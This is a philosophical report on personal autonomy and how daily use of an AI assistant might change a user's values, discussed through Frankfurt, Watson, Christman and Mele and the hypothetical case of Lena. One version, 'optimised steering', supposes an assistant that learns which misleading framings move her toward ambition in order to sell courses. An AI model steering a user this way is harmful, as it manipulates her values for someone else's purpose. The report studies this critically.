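# Personal autonomy and the loss of control over one's own values under long-term algorithmic influence

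## What autonomy is, and what it would be to lose it

Personal autonomy is self-government by an individual. It means deciding and acting on one's own values, and having the abilities to do so. The idea is modeled on political autonomy. People of a region who demand autonomy deny that outsiders have rightful authority over them, and a person who claims autonomy denies that others have such authority over some part of her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) opens with this comparison and raises a difficulty that the political case lacks. It is easy to see how a president or an army could bully the other, because they are two parties, but in a single person the ruler and the ruled are the same.

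Immanuel Kant tied autonomy to morality in the eighteenth century, arguing that the will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law instead of taking one from a ruler or a church. Personal autonomy is a broader notion. It covers careers, friendships and free time, and a person can have it even if they act immorally. The modern debate about it began in the 1970s, when the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin asked which decisions deserve protection from well-meaning interference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* summarizes their answer as the decisions rooted in a person's own values and commitments.

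Some AI companions (chatbots for emotional engagement) now have tens of millions of active users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, lists effects on how people form beliefs and preferences among the risks to human autonomy. It also notes that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI, and that they have done very little long-term work on sustained chatbot use. Without a definition, researchers running a long-term study would not know what to measure.

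### Values of one's own, and the abilities to use them

Most accounts of autonomy combine two requirements, authenticity and competence, each of which *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) treats as a family of conditions. Authenticity requires that the values a person acts on be her own. Competence requires the abilities needed to form, weigh and act on her values, such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), a paper on AI systems that support decisions, adds memory, imagination, planning and emotional regulation to these abilities.

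A person can meet either condition without the other. After a third night shift, someone may know what matters to her but be too tired to plan a week around it. Someone else may very skillfully pursue values that another person installed in her.

The authenticity condition leaves open how to tell whether a value is one's own. Some philosophers consider whether the person endorses it now. Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires is the best-known version of this view. Others, such as John Christman, consider how she came to hold it. Some believe that a hidden true self determines which values are hers, but the condition requires only a distinction between values that are hers and values that are not.

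A person whose life revolves around other people can still be autonomous under the common definition, which is acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because they took it to glorify a self-sufficient person untouched by relationships. Feminist philosophers now mostly use the common definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*.

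Autonomy also differs from freedom. Freedom roughly concerns whether anything stops a person from doing what she wants, while autonomy concerns the wants themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead includes agency, the opportunity and freedom to enact one's choices, as a part of autonomy alongside authenticity, with competence underlying both. This difference matters little for changes of value, because someone can tamper with a person's values without limiting what she is free to do.

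The word "authentic" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* calls a decision authentic when it matches the commitments a person holds when she decides. The authenticity condition also requires that those commitments be her own.

### Preferences, values and how far a claim reaches

A value is a lasting standard by which a person ranks options across many situations. A preference holds between particular options and may not involve any standard. Karlan's example is choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, which involves no commitment. Suppose a woman prefers the Tuesday shift to the Thursday one because her choir meets on Thursdays. If the choir moves to Tuesdays, she will prefer the Thursday shift, even though her values are the same.

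A change in beliefs can also change a person's choices without changing her values. If the same woman comes to think that her family needs money, she may chase a promotion for her family's sake while ranking her values as she always had. Anyone who wants to show that an AI system changed a person's values therefore has to rule out two ordinary explanations of her new choices, that her circumstances changed or that she came to believe something new, whether true or false.

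Claims about autonomy also vary in scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral and political autonomy gives the example of addicted smokers, who govern their lives in general but cannot control their smoking. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, distinguish the autonomy of a preference or choice from the autonomy of a person, which on their view depends on the social conditions she lives under. Buijsman and colleagues consider autonomy within a domain, which is broader than a single choice but narrower than a whole life. They accept that some losses within a domain are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided, for example, may be better off if she produces better code with an AI assistant. They think it is much worse to lose control over one's values. That seems right, and not only because values are important. A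 person uses her values to decide how much each domain matters, so if she loses her mental arithmetic but keeps control over her values, she can still decide whether mental arithmetic is worth having.

The degree of autonomy at issue also matters. Basic autonomy is the status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, and any plausible theory grants it to most adults. Ideal autonomy, free of all manipulative and self-distorting influence, may be something very few people reach. Denying someone basic autonomy is a serious step because that status stops others from running her life for her own good. Most worries about AI influence are better read as claims about a person's autonomy with respect to one or a few of her values. For example, a person may fall short of autonomy with respect to her ambition and still have every right to decide what job she takes.

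### Control over values that nobody chose

Nobody chooses their values from scratch. People get their first values from parents, school and accident, and they cannot adopt new ones just by deciding to, any more than they can decide to find a dull song beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy accepts the general point that nobody governs herself free of influences she never authorised. If control over one's values required choosing them from scratch, no one would have it, and no AI system could take it away.

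Control over one's values is like control over one's beliefs. A person can't believe at will that it is raining, but she has control over the belief in the sense that she can look out of the window and her belief will follow what she sees. Likewise, control over one's values is the ability to examine them and to keep or revise them in the light of reasons.

To examine a value, a person needs some awareness of it. Buijsman and colleagues propose, as a minimal condition for an authentic change of values, that the person could in principle become aware of the change. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the change fits her practical identity, the central commitments through which she sees her situation, deliberates and acts. She keeps a value if she holds on to it when the only thing against it is pressure, such as repetition or flattery. She can revise it if a good enough reason against it would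 persuade her.

Philosophers disagree about which reasons count. In *Autonomy, ethical*, Reath (1998) contrasts an approach that allows any value the person accepts on her own with one that requires the capacity to modify one's values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. On the objective approach, a plainly immoral or self-defeating value suggests that its holder lacks autonomy. The definition of control fits either approach, but the objective one is risky in this setting because a company or government with firm opinions about the good life could describe its own meddling as a gain in its users' autonomy.

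Some philosophers doubt that control is the right model. Structural accounts hold that a value is one's own because of how it fits the rest of one's mind now. Strict defenders of these accounts say that a person can act autonomously on a desire so central to her that she could not possibly will to resist it. It would indeed be odd to call a mother unfree because no argument would get her to abandon her child. But the example is weaker than it looks, because she may have examined that commitment and found nothing that tells against it. A mother who had lost the ability to question the commitment would be in a different position, even if she behaved identically, and the definition applies to her position. There are probably harder cases in between.

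### Four losses

Philosophers mostly agree that brainwashing and addiction are textbook threats to autonomy, but they disagree about why. Autonomy can fail in at least four different ways.

A person can act against values she still holds. Karlan describes Hallie, a hiring manager who cares about being fair to every applicant. When more than 250 people apply for an entry-level job, she runs their applications through a filter that looks for markers of success in education and past employment. She interviews six of the fifteen people it returns and hires someone who does the job well. Since such filters can carry or worsen human biases, she has quite possibly run an unfair search without knowing it. Her values haven't changed, and if someone tells her how the filter works, she will object because she still cares about fairness.

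Now suppose someone had changed Hallie's concern for fairness instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypnotist who interferes with a subject's second-order desires, meaning her desires about which of her desires should move her. If this subject learns what she is doing, she may approve, because the hypnotist has replaced her values. An inauthentic value shift is a change that leaves a person with values that are not her own. People also replace their values by growing up, having children or thinking again, and these changes need not be inauthentic.

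Buijsman and colleagues consider changed values the more worrying harm because they are harder to detect and repair. They argue that removing the AI system may be enough to restore a lost competence, and that introspection can reveal when a person is failing to act as she wants. Introspection gives no such warning to a person whose values have shifted, and if she does discover the shift, she must decide which of two inconsistent sets of values to give up. Their point about repair is persuasive, but the one about introspection is weaker, since Hallie's values were intact and introspection still would not have revealed the biased filter.

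A person can also lose the ability to revise her values while the values themselves stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy describes a hypothetical education that leaves a pupil unable to question her own attitudes, so that her "programmers" govern her. With AI, the process would presumably be less dramatic than indoctrination. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a governance framework for human-like AI, describes "substitution", in which a system used over a long period gradually takes over functions that belonged to the user. Weighing what matters could be one of them. So far, the evidence that disuse weakens judgement comes from other tasks. In one clinical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was approximately 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Detecting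 tumours is very different from weighing values, and it is not known whether the ability to weigh values fades in the same way.

The remaining loss requires no change in the person. It occurs when someone else gains the power to change her values, whether or not they ever use it. Relational accounts take such power seriously because they hold that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations to others, including their power over her. Some philosophers go further and deny autonomy to anyone who forms her plans under another's constraint, even if she entered the arrangement voluntarily. The standard objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral and political autonomy, is that the word would then apply only to ways of life the theorist approves of. For example, a woman who freely and rationally took a vow of obedience would lose her autonomy by taking it. Defenders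 reply that the values they build into the concept can be minimal enough for reasonable people of many outlooks to accept. Unlike the woman who takes the vow, a user of an AI system may not know whom she is obeying.

The losses often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a warning label on the filter would help Hallie but not the hypnotist's subject.

### Lena's case

Brainwashing and addiction are extreme cases, and a daily chat with an AI assistant usually resembles neither. A hypothetical case closer to ordinary life is a harder test.

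Lena, a hospital pharmacist, talks to an AI assistant every day for ten months about rotas, awkward colleagues, what to cook, and whether to apply for a more senior post. At the start she ranks her family and her choir above promotion, but by the end she ranks promotion first. The change affects which shifts she takes, how she spends a free evening and what she regrets. She is content, and her values have changed even though her family does not need the money and her circumstances are much the same.

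Lena's contentment is poor evidence that she has kept her autonomy. *Situating Vulnerability* points out that a user who has gradually outsourced her judgement may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. Discontent would also be poor evidence that she had lost her autonomy, since people regret changes of heart that were wholly their own. Her ambition is not the problem either. Anyone who finds her story sad can test whether they are objecting to ambition by imagining the story in reverse, with Lena ambitious at the start and devoted to her choir at the end. If the objection disappears, it was to ambition.

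What happened during the ten months differs between four versions of the case.

In "argument", whenever the subject came up, the assistant offered considerations on both sides, including what the senior post would pay, how many rehearsals she would miss, and what the work is like. Lena weighed them and over time came to favor promotion.

In "optimised steering", the company behind the assistant trained it to raise sales of career courses, and nobody there need have had a view about Lena's choir. The assistant learned from her replies which framings move her. For example, she might be unmoved by talk of salary but respond to mentions of younger colleagues overtaking her, so the assistant came to make such mentions often.

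In "Unaimed lean", training left the assistant with a constant slant towards treating professional advancement as the natural use of a person's time, and this pushed Lena in that direction day after day. There was no sales target, nobody intended the slant, and possibly nobody knows about it.

In "request", Lena told the assistant early on that she wanted to be more ambitious and asked for its help, which it gave.

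This report will test each account of autonomy, manipulation or legitimate value change by its verdicts on these four versions and the reasons behind them. Lena ends up with the same ranking and is equally content in all four, so an account that distinguishes them has to do so by how the ranking came about, what Lena can still do with it, or who could change it again. Some pairs are harder to tell apart than others. A single day's transcript from "argument" might read almost exactly like one from "unaimed lean". "Optimised steering" and "request" could use identical framings and differ only in Lena's early wish. "Optimised steering" and "unaimed lean" could push her equally hard in the same direction, although only the steering serves anyone's purpose, in this case a company's sales target.

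## Present endorsement as the mark of one's own values

On structural accounts, whether a value is a person's own depends only on what she is like now. Lena's ambition is her own if she endorses it, however she came to have it. The accounts differ on what endorsement is. It could be a further desire, a judgement about what is worth doing, a long-term policy, or just the lack of any wish to change.

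### Desires about desires

The best-known version comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt calls desires to do things first-order desires. People have many of these at once, and he reserves the word "will" for the one that actually leads a person to act. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or to lack some desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better, but does not want to take it. If he also wanted the craving to lead him to take the drug, he would have a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

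Frankfurt then describes three addicts, all of whom will take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates the craving and wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. When he gives in, he can meaningfully claim that a force other than his own moved him, even though the craving is in his own head. The wanton addict may also feel both the craving and an aversion to the drug, but he doesn't care which one moves him. He can be clever about getting the drug, but for Frankfurt his indifference to his own motives means he is not a person in the full sense. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

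Frankfurt's willing addict wants to be moved by his craving for a drug. Frankfurt thinks the addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he wanted it to or not, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will, because by wanting the craving he has made it his own. In *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, Rostbøll (2004) finds two conceptions of freedom in this case that Frankfurt does not distinguish. The first requires that a person could have had a different will, while the second requires only that she have the will she wants. Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt's later work drops the first requirement, which matters for Lena's case.

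### Judgements and policies

Frankfurt doesn't restrict what a second-order volition can be based on, and he allows that people may form theirs capriciously. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, ties ownership to judgement instead. To value something is to think it good or worth pursuing, and a person can want something without thinking it good in any way. Watson's example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees no benefit in the injury, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh.

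Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations behind her judgements about what to do all things considered, from her motivational system, the considerations that actually move her. On Watson's account, she acts freely when she does what she judges best, and unfreely when something else in her motivational system prevents this. Her values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life.

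This is closer than Frankfurt's hierarchy to what people usually mean by values. It also allows for attitudes that sound like values but aren't. Someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still feel guilty at the thought of it, and may even call it wicked, when she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson treats her aversion as a leftover of her upbringing, not as part of what she values. A pharmacist could feel guilty about an idle evening in the same way.

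Gerald Dworkin built an account of autonomy on much the same hierarchy as Frankfurt's, in which a person reflects on her motives and asks whether she identifies with them or would rather override them. Michael Bratman adds a role for time by locating a person's standpoint partly in her self-governing policies, which are standing commitments about which desires to treat as reasons when she deliberates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such views are appealing because people persist through time, and their plans help make them more than a sequence of mental states. Suppose Lena has a policy of giving her choir extra weight whenever a shift clashes with a rehearsal. Longing for the senior post one evening would not show that her values had changed, because for that she would have to revise the policy.

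### What makes the endorsement one's own?

Suppose that Lena's desire for promotion is hers because she wants it to move her to act. This second want is also a desire, and she might have it in the way the wanton has his craving, without caring whether it prevails. If it takes a third desire to make the second one hers, it will take a fourth to make the third one hers, and so on without end. If it doesn't take a third, then some desires are a person's own without a further desire endorsing them, and Frankfurt has to explain what is special about them.

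Watson pressed this objection in 1975. He argued that higher-order desires only add more desires to the conflict, and that none of them has special standing. He also thought Frankfurt had the order of deliberation backwards, because people mostly ask first which course of action is worth taking and only then want the matching desire to prevail.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in his 1971 essay. He proposed that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to a desire, because the commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question open. Watson found this arbitrary, since declining to ask a question does not answer it. As Rostbøll recounts, Frankfurt responded in a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness", by comparing the commitment to checking a sum. A person could repeat the calculation forever, but at some point she accepts the result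 without reservation, believing that no further accurate check would change her mind. On this view, stopping is not arbitrary when no conflict or doubt remains.

That seems a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness. But a sum has a correct answer, and a careful person stops doubting because she has probably found it. Frankfurt names nothing that a commitment to a desire has to get right, so the end of doubt can't show that the commitment is correct, and many things can end doubt.

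Frankfurt later moved away from decisions, since a person can fail to identify with a decision she has made. In "The Faintest Passion" he appealed instead to satisfaction, which means having no interest in making changes. Satisfaction doesn't require her to judge that her desires are fine as they are, a judgement that would itself need endorsing. In his 2004 Stanford lectures, published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt treats identification as the default. People make their attitudes their own by accepting them, whether warmly or in weary resignation.

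Satisfaction stops the regress, but it is a minimal requirement. Rostbøll points out that the satisfied person resembles the wanton, since neither has any interest in changing their motives, and concludes that we need to know how she came to be satisfied. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, agrees that satisfaction ends the regress but finds it too weak to be a criterion of personhood. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, goes further and faults the whole approach of basing identification on a person's attitudes to her own desires.

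Watson tries to stop the regress by arguing that a person can disown some of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. If she disowned all of them, she would have no standpoint left and would no longer be an agent, so it makes no sense to demand that she endorse the whole set. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this only moves the regress, because one can now ask what makes these supposedly rational values rational, and Watson offers no criteria. This is a good objection to his claim that the values are rational. It is weaker against his claim that they are her own, because she can doubt some of her values only from the standpoint of others. But his argument doesn't help if someone else has arranged that standpoint.

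### Manufactured endorsement

The main objection to structural accounts is a short argument:

1. On a structural account, a value is a person's own if she now endorses it in the right way, and how she came to endorse it makes no difference.
2. Her endorsement is itself a state of mind, and it has causes.
3. An influence that can change the value can, given enough time, change the endorsement as well.
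4. So an influence that changes both leaves her with a value that counts as her own.

The first premise just describes the accounts, and the second is hard to deny, so the argument depends mainly on the third. That premise is true by stipulation in the case of the hypnotist who rewrites a subject's second-order desires, and in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where a state conditions its citizens to want the lives it assigns them. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether those citizens might have perfectly effective second-order volitions, and he concedes in a footnote that the problem applies equally to his own account.

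Real people's values are harder to change, because endorsing a value is tied to other attitudes. Lena's endorsement is connected to what she regrets, whom she admires and what she has promised other people. Changing it alone would probably leave her restless, and the new value would then fail Frankfurt's later test. This is a good reason to doubt that a quick influence could succeed, but a weaker reason to doubt that a slow one could, since it would have time to change the surrounding attitudes too. Bratman's policies would presumably take longest to change, because Lena would have to revise them and then live by the new ones, but ten months of daily conversation is a long time. Whether any AI system can do this is an empirical question, and the argument requires only that it be possible.

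On structural accounts, a value is a person's own if she currently endorses it. If an influence changes the value but not what she endorses, the new value feels foreign to her and doesn't count as her own. If an influence can also change what she endorses, the new value does count as hers. These accounts then have the odd implication that she appears more autonomous when the influence on her is more thorough.

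Frankfurt more or less accepts this. In his 1971 essay, he considers a willing addict whom someone else has deliberately made an addict. He holds that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for the light going on. He also sees nothing incoherent in one person being responsible for another person's will being free. In later work he denies that caring about something has to originate in reasons or be supported by them, so there are even fewer ways for a manufactured concern to fall short. But responsibility is different from autonomy, and one can hold Lena responsible for the rehearsals she misses while also thinking that someone has taken over her values.

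Dworkin at first tried to avoid the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quotes his 1976 restriction that identifying with one's motives does not count if others have influenced the identification so decisively that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice". This handles the hypnotist case, but only by considering how the identification arose, which a strictly structural account does not do. It also leaves open the main question of which kinds of influence disqualify a choice. By 1988 Dworkin no longer required a person to identify with her motives, provided that she could change her preferences in light of uncompelled reflection and act on them. That ability is close to control over one's values, although the word "uncompelled" brings back some of the difficulty of saying which influences disqualify a choice.

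### The reply that everything has causes

Defenders of structural accounts can answer that every standpoint has outside causes. Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, requires any adequate theory to explain how a self-governing agent can emerge from earlier events that were not her doing. If outside causes disqualified an endorsement, all of Lena's would fail, including any she might now rely on to reject her ambition. On Frankfurt's view, what matters is a person's present effort to manage herself, not how she came to be who she is. This view appeals to people wary of paternalism, because nobody can then dismiss a person's values by pointing to their origins.

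But the reply shows only that having causes does not by itself disqualify an endorsement, and some kinds of cause still might. All beliefs have causes too, yet we distinguish a belief that someone formed by looking from one that a hypnotist planted.

To defeat the objection, a defender needs the stronger claim that the kind of cause never matters. That claim is hard to accept because it implies that a thoroughly brainwashed person governs herself as well as anyone else does. Brainwashing could still be wrong because it was cruel or dishonest, but once it had fully worked, nobody could make the usual complaint that the victim had lost her autonomy.

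The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related puzzle, the "ab initio problem". If a person's authority over herself ultimately rests on something she never endorsed, her autonomy seems to begin with something about which she was not autonomous. The reply is stronger here, since everyone has to begin somewhere. Even so, beginning with values formed in childhood seems different from beginning again in mid-career with values shaped by a company's sales target.

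### Lena at the end, and halfway

A person can be content with her life and still dislike her ambition, so contentment does not imply endorsement. Suppose, then, that after ten months Lena wants to be moved by her ambition, judges the senior post to be worth the missed rehearsals, plans accordingly and feels no urge to change. Her ambition is then her own by every structural test, and equally so in "argument", "optimised steering", "unaimed lean" and "request".

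Frankfurt's early work does offer one way to tell some of them apart, because it holds that a free will could have been different. Suppose Lena came to want her ambition to matter less. In "argument" the assistant would discuss this with her too, and the ambition would presumably weaken. In "optimised steering" it might return to whichever framings had worked before, and the ambition would outlast her wish to weaken it. If so, Lena as she is now resembles the willing addict, whose craving, as Scanlon observes, matches his wishes only by luck. She pursues promotion of her own free will, but her will is not free because it would stay the same even if she wanted it to change.

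The other two versions are less clear. In "unaimed lean", the slant would continue unchanged if she changed her mind, and she might or might not be able to overcome it. In "request", a lot depends on whether the assistant would stop if she asked. Her present endorsement is the same in every version. The versions differ in what would happen if she withdrew it, and Frankfurt's later test of satisfaction does not depend on that.

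The accounts are more useful for Lena five months in, when she has started taking extra shifts and still minds missing choir. Frankfurt thinks that an unresolved conflict among second-order desires can leave a person with no second-order volition and, in a severe case, make her a bystander to her own motives. Watson allows for tensions that a person cannot resolve, but is inclined to think that when the split is bad enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none. So at this stage perhaps neither ranking is clearly hers, but that does not mean that anyone has interfered with her. Some critics of Frankfurt, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regard ambivalence as inescapable for people who have inherited conflicting traditions, and anyone who weighs a hard choice honestly will probably feel some.

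The kind of conflict Lena feels is more informative. Suppose a remark about younger colleagues gives her a pang of envy, but on calm reflection she sees no reason to care. Watson would class the pang with the leftover aversion to divorce, and an extra shift she took because of it would not express her values. Such pangs are likely to be more common in "optimised steering" and "unaimed lean", where the pressure need not go through her judgement. In "request" she sides with her ambition from early on and wants to overcome her attachment to free evenings. In "argument" she may be undecided between two rankings, each supported by reasons she accepts.

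These are only tendencies. A good argument can also cause a pang before it convinces, and if Lena's state of mind at five months were the same in two versions, the accounts would imply the same verdict on both. Lena may also have few cool moments if the assistant revives the pang every evening. Watson notes that some desires distort a person's judgement for as long as they last, so that she sees clearly only before and afterwards.

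The verdict also reverses as the change continues. Frankfurt describes a kind of psychic immune response by which people push away desires they find unacceptable, sometimes without noticing. In the second month, this would help Lena hold on to her old ranking. By the eighth, if her endorsement has shifted, the desire she finds unacceptable is her lingering wish to be at rehearsal, and she will push that away instead.

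## The history of a value as the mark of its being one's own

Lena endorses her ambition at the end of all four versions of her case, so we can't tell from her present state of mind which version she lived through. On historical accounts, a value is a person's own only if she acquired it in the right way.

### Ann and Beth

The best-known argument for these accounts comes from a story in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells a later version. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy. She has thought critically about her priorities for years and is confident that long days at the office would spoil a rich life. Their dean wants her to be like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires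 psychologists, who trace Ann's productivity to her unusual hierarchy of values, and brainwashers, who give Beth the same hierarchy overnight and erase every value that competes with it. Beth then stays late to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

Beth's psychology now matches Ann's where work is concerned. If Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and Beth's is not, the difference must lie in how each woman came by her devotion, since it can't lie in what they now want, judge or endorse. In that case, two people with the same present psychology can differ in autonomy because of their histories.

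The argument depends on the judgement that Beth's devotion isn't her own. Some philosophers resist the similar judgement that a victim of such manipulation isn't responsible for what she does. Manuel Vargas, whom Cyr quotes, thinks that if manipulators made Beth evil for a single day, she would be responsible for what she did that day. But a person may be responsible without being autonomous. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that our intuitions about such victims are really about their autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require.

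Perhaps we judge Beth as we do only because we are angry at the dean. De Marco and Cyr describe a case with no manipulator, in which a very kind woman named Natalie wakes up with the values of a killer because of a strange electromagnetic storm over her house. If Natalie also seems to have lost her autonomy, then a value can fail to be a person's own even though nobody meant to change it.

### Frankfurt's reply

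Frankfurt's view that origins don't matter applies to Beth too, so on this view, if she is wholehearted, she is as autonomous as Ann. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt as saying that when a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as his responsibility is concerned. Frankfurt says much the same about a choice's autonomy in an earlier passage that De Marco and Cyr quote.

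Frankfurt adds that a person's desires and attitudes are genuinely hers only if they are fairly well integrated into her general psychic condition. He could therefore argue that Beth's new values are not yet her own on the first morning, when she may still remember the friends she meant to see and why she used to go home at five. But this conflict would fade as she built a life around her new values, and a change as slow as Lena's might never produce one.

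A review of Mele's *Manipulated Agents* (2019) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that Frankfurt could read "identification" historically and say that a manipulated person doesn't really identify with her new desire. That would give the intuitive verdict on Beth, but Frankfurt would have to give up the claim that origins are irrelevant.

### Christman's condition

John Christman's condition concerns how a person would react to the way her value developed. It began as an account of desires in Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), which accepts that nobody is self-made. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the original conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

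1. she did not resist its development when attending to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not arise, or would not have arisen, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection involved is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, extended the model to values and character traits. He also admitted the difficulty that a person's attitude to a trait can differ from their attitude to how they got it. For example, someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques their teacher used.

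Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* (2009) handles the piano player better. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, reproduces its five conditions, which apply to a person's "basic organizing values and commitments". Two concern competence: the person must be able to form effective intentions to act on the value, and to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives. The other three describe a hypothetical test. If she reflected on the value critically and at length, under a variety of conditions and with an adequate description of the historical processes that produced it, she must not be alienated from it. She would be alienated if she felt and judged that she couldn't sustain it "as part of an acceptable autobiographical narrative organized by her diachronic practical identity", meaning her practical identity over time. Her reflection must also not be constrained by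 factors that distort it. The main change from Christman's 1991 account is that she must be able to live with the value while knowing its history, though she may dislike the history itself.

Christman describes alienation as feeling constrained by a trait and decidedly wanting to repudiate it. Quante objects that Christman wavers between ordinary and deep alienation. If any alienation disqualifies a value, the test is too demanding for people with normal mixed feelings, but if only deep alienation does, it excludes little besides severe inner breakdown. The distinction matters for Lena, who might hear the whole story and feel uneasy without wanting to give up her ambition.

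The test is also hypothetical, so a person can pass without ever having reflected. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Politics of Persons* argues that this is too weak, since someone who had never asked what a good life is could count as fully autonomous. But a test that required actual reflection on each value would probably disqualify most of the values that most people have. Christman himself worried, in his 1993 reply, that accidental factors could affect the imagined outcome. Lena, for example, might react differently on a day when a colleague had just insulted her. Imagining her reflection under a variety of conditions solves part of this problem.

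### Mele's condition

Mele's condition concerns what happened to the person, regardless of what she would think of it. In the 1995 book, a value is not autonomously hers if someone or something installed it by bypassing her capacities for control over her mental life and left her practically unable to shed it. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* gives as examples the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. The dean's brainwashers bypassed these capacities in Beth.

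According to a more detailed condition in Mele's later work, a person is not responsible for an action if four things are true. First, for years her values ruled out even a desire to act that way. Second, she was responsible for having those values. Third, recent manipulation suddenly and radically transformed them and made the action attractive, and she neither consented to the manipulation nor is responsible for it. Fourth, either her new values leave her unable to do otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could not, or any ability she has to do otherwise comes only from implanted values radically unlike her old ones.

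Christman and Mele can disagree about Beth. Suppose she learns what the dean did and, being devoted to philosophy, is grateful. For Mele, her gratitude does not make that devotion her own, because the gratitude comes from the values that the brainwashers gave her. Christman can agree only if he counts those values, or the brainwashing, as distorting her reflection.

### Change by small steps

Lena doesn't meet Mele's later conditions in any version of her case. Her old values never ruled out wanting the senior post, her change over ten months wasn't sudden, and she still cares about her family and her choir. But the conditions describe only one way of losing responsibility, so failing to meet them doesn't show that she kept her autonomy. The idea of bypassing might still apply to her.

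The speed of a change does not seem to matter in itself. De Marco and Cyr mention new parents and religious converts who report radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we don't usually think of such people as victims. Conversely, if the brainwashers had altered Beth by a hundredth each night for a hundred nights, this would be no better than altering her all at once, unless she could notice the changes during the day and resist them. Gradual change is less threatening only if the person uses the extra time to respond to it with their own capacities.

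In "optimised steering", Lena does use her own capacities. When the assistant mentions that a younger colleague has just got a promotion, she thinks about her own position and asks for an extra shift. The company could fairly say that its assistant, unlike the brainwashers, works through her thinking at every step.

Lena probably assessed only particular shifts and remarks, and never the new ranking they added up to, but most people's values change this way. A man who moves to the country may gradually come to care more about quiet than company without ever reviewing the change, yet nobody has bypassed his judgment.

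A better answer concerns how the assistant chooses what to say. Suppose Lena's judgement catches all but one in fifty misleading framings. If she hears a new one every evening for 300 evenings, about six will succeed. An assistant that learns from her replies can repeat those six and drop the other 294. The result then depends on the few times her judgement fails, even though it works nearly every time. When a consideration leaves her unmoved, that counts against the change in "argument", but in "optimised steering" it only leads the assistant to try another.

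It is reasonable to call this bypassing, because Mele's condition is about control, and a person can think at every step without controlling the outcome. But the argument assumes that the successful framings are misleading or irrelevant. If only accurate information about the senior post had moved Lena, the company's interest in selling courses would not show that it had bypassed her judgement.

### Reflection that the influence has shaped

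Christman's test has a different problem with slow change, because the influence has already changed the person who reflects on it. In the tenth month, Lena might learn that the company chose remarks about younger colleagues because they worked on her, and reply that she is grateful. If her reaction settles the matter, her ambition passes the test. This is again the problem of manufactured endorsement, which Christman's attention to history was supposed to avoid.

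Christman excludes factors that distort reflection, but it isn't obvious which factors those are in Lena's case. If we count her ambition as one, we assume that it isn't hers, which the test was supposed to establish. If we count only things like exhaustion, fear and false beliefs, a well-rested and well-informed Lena may still approve of her ambition because she is ambitious.

Letting the earlier Lena judge whether the value is her own wouldn't help. In the first month she would probably have hated the idea of ranking promotion above her family, but people often hate the idea of values they later adopt for good reasons. A student who despises gardening, for example, is not the right judge of whether his love of it at sixty is his own.

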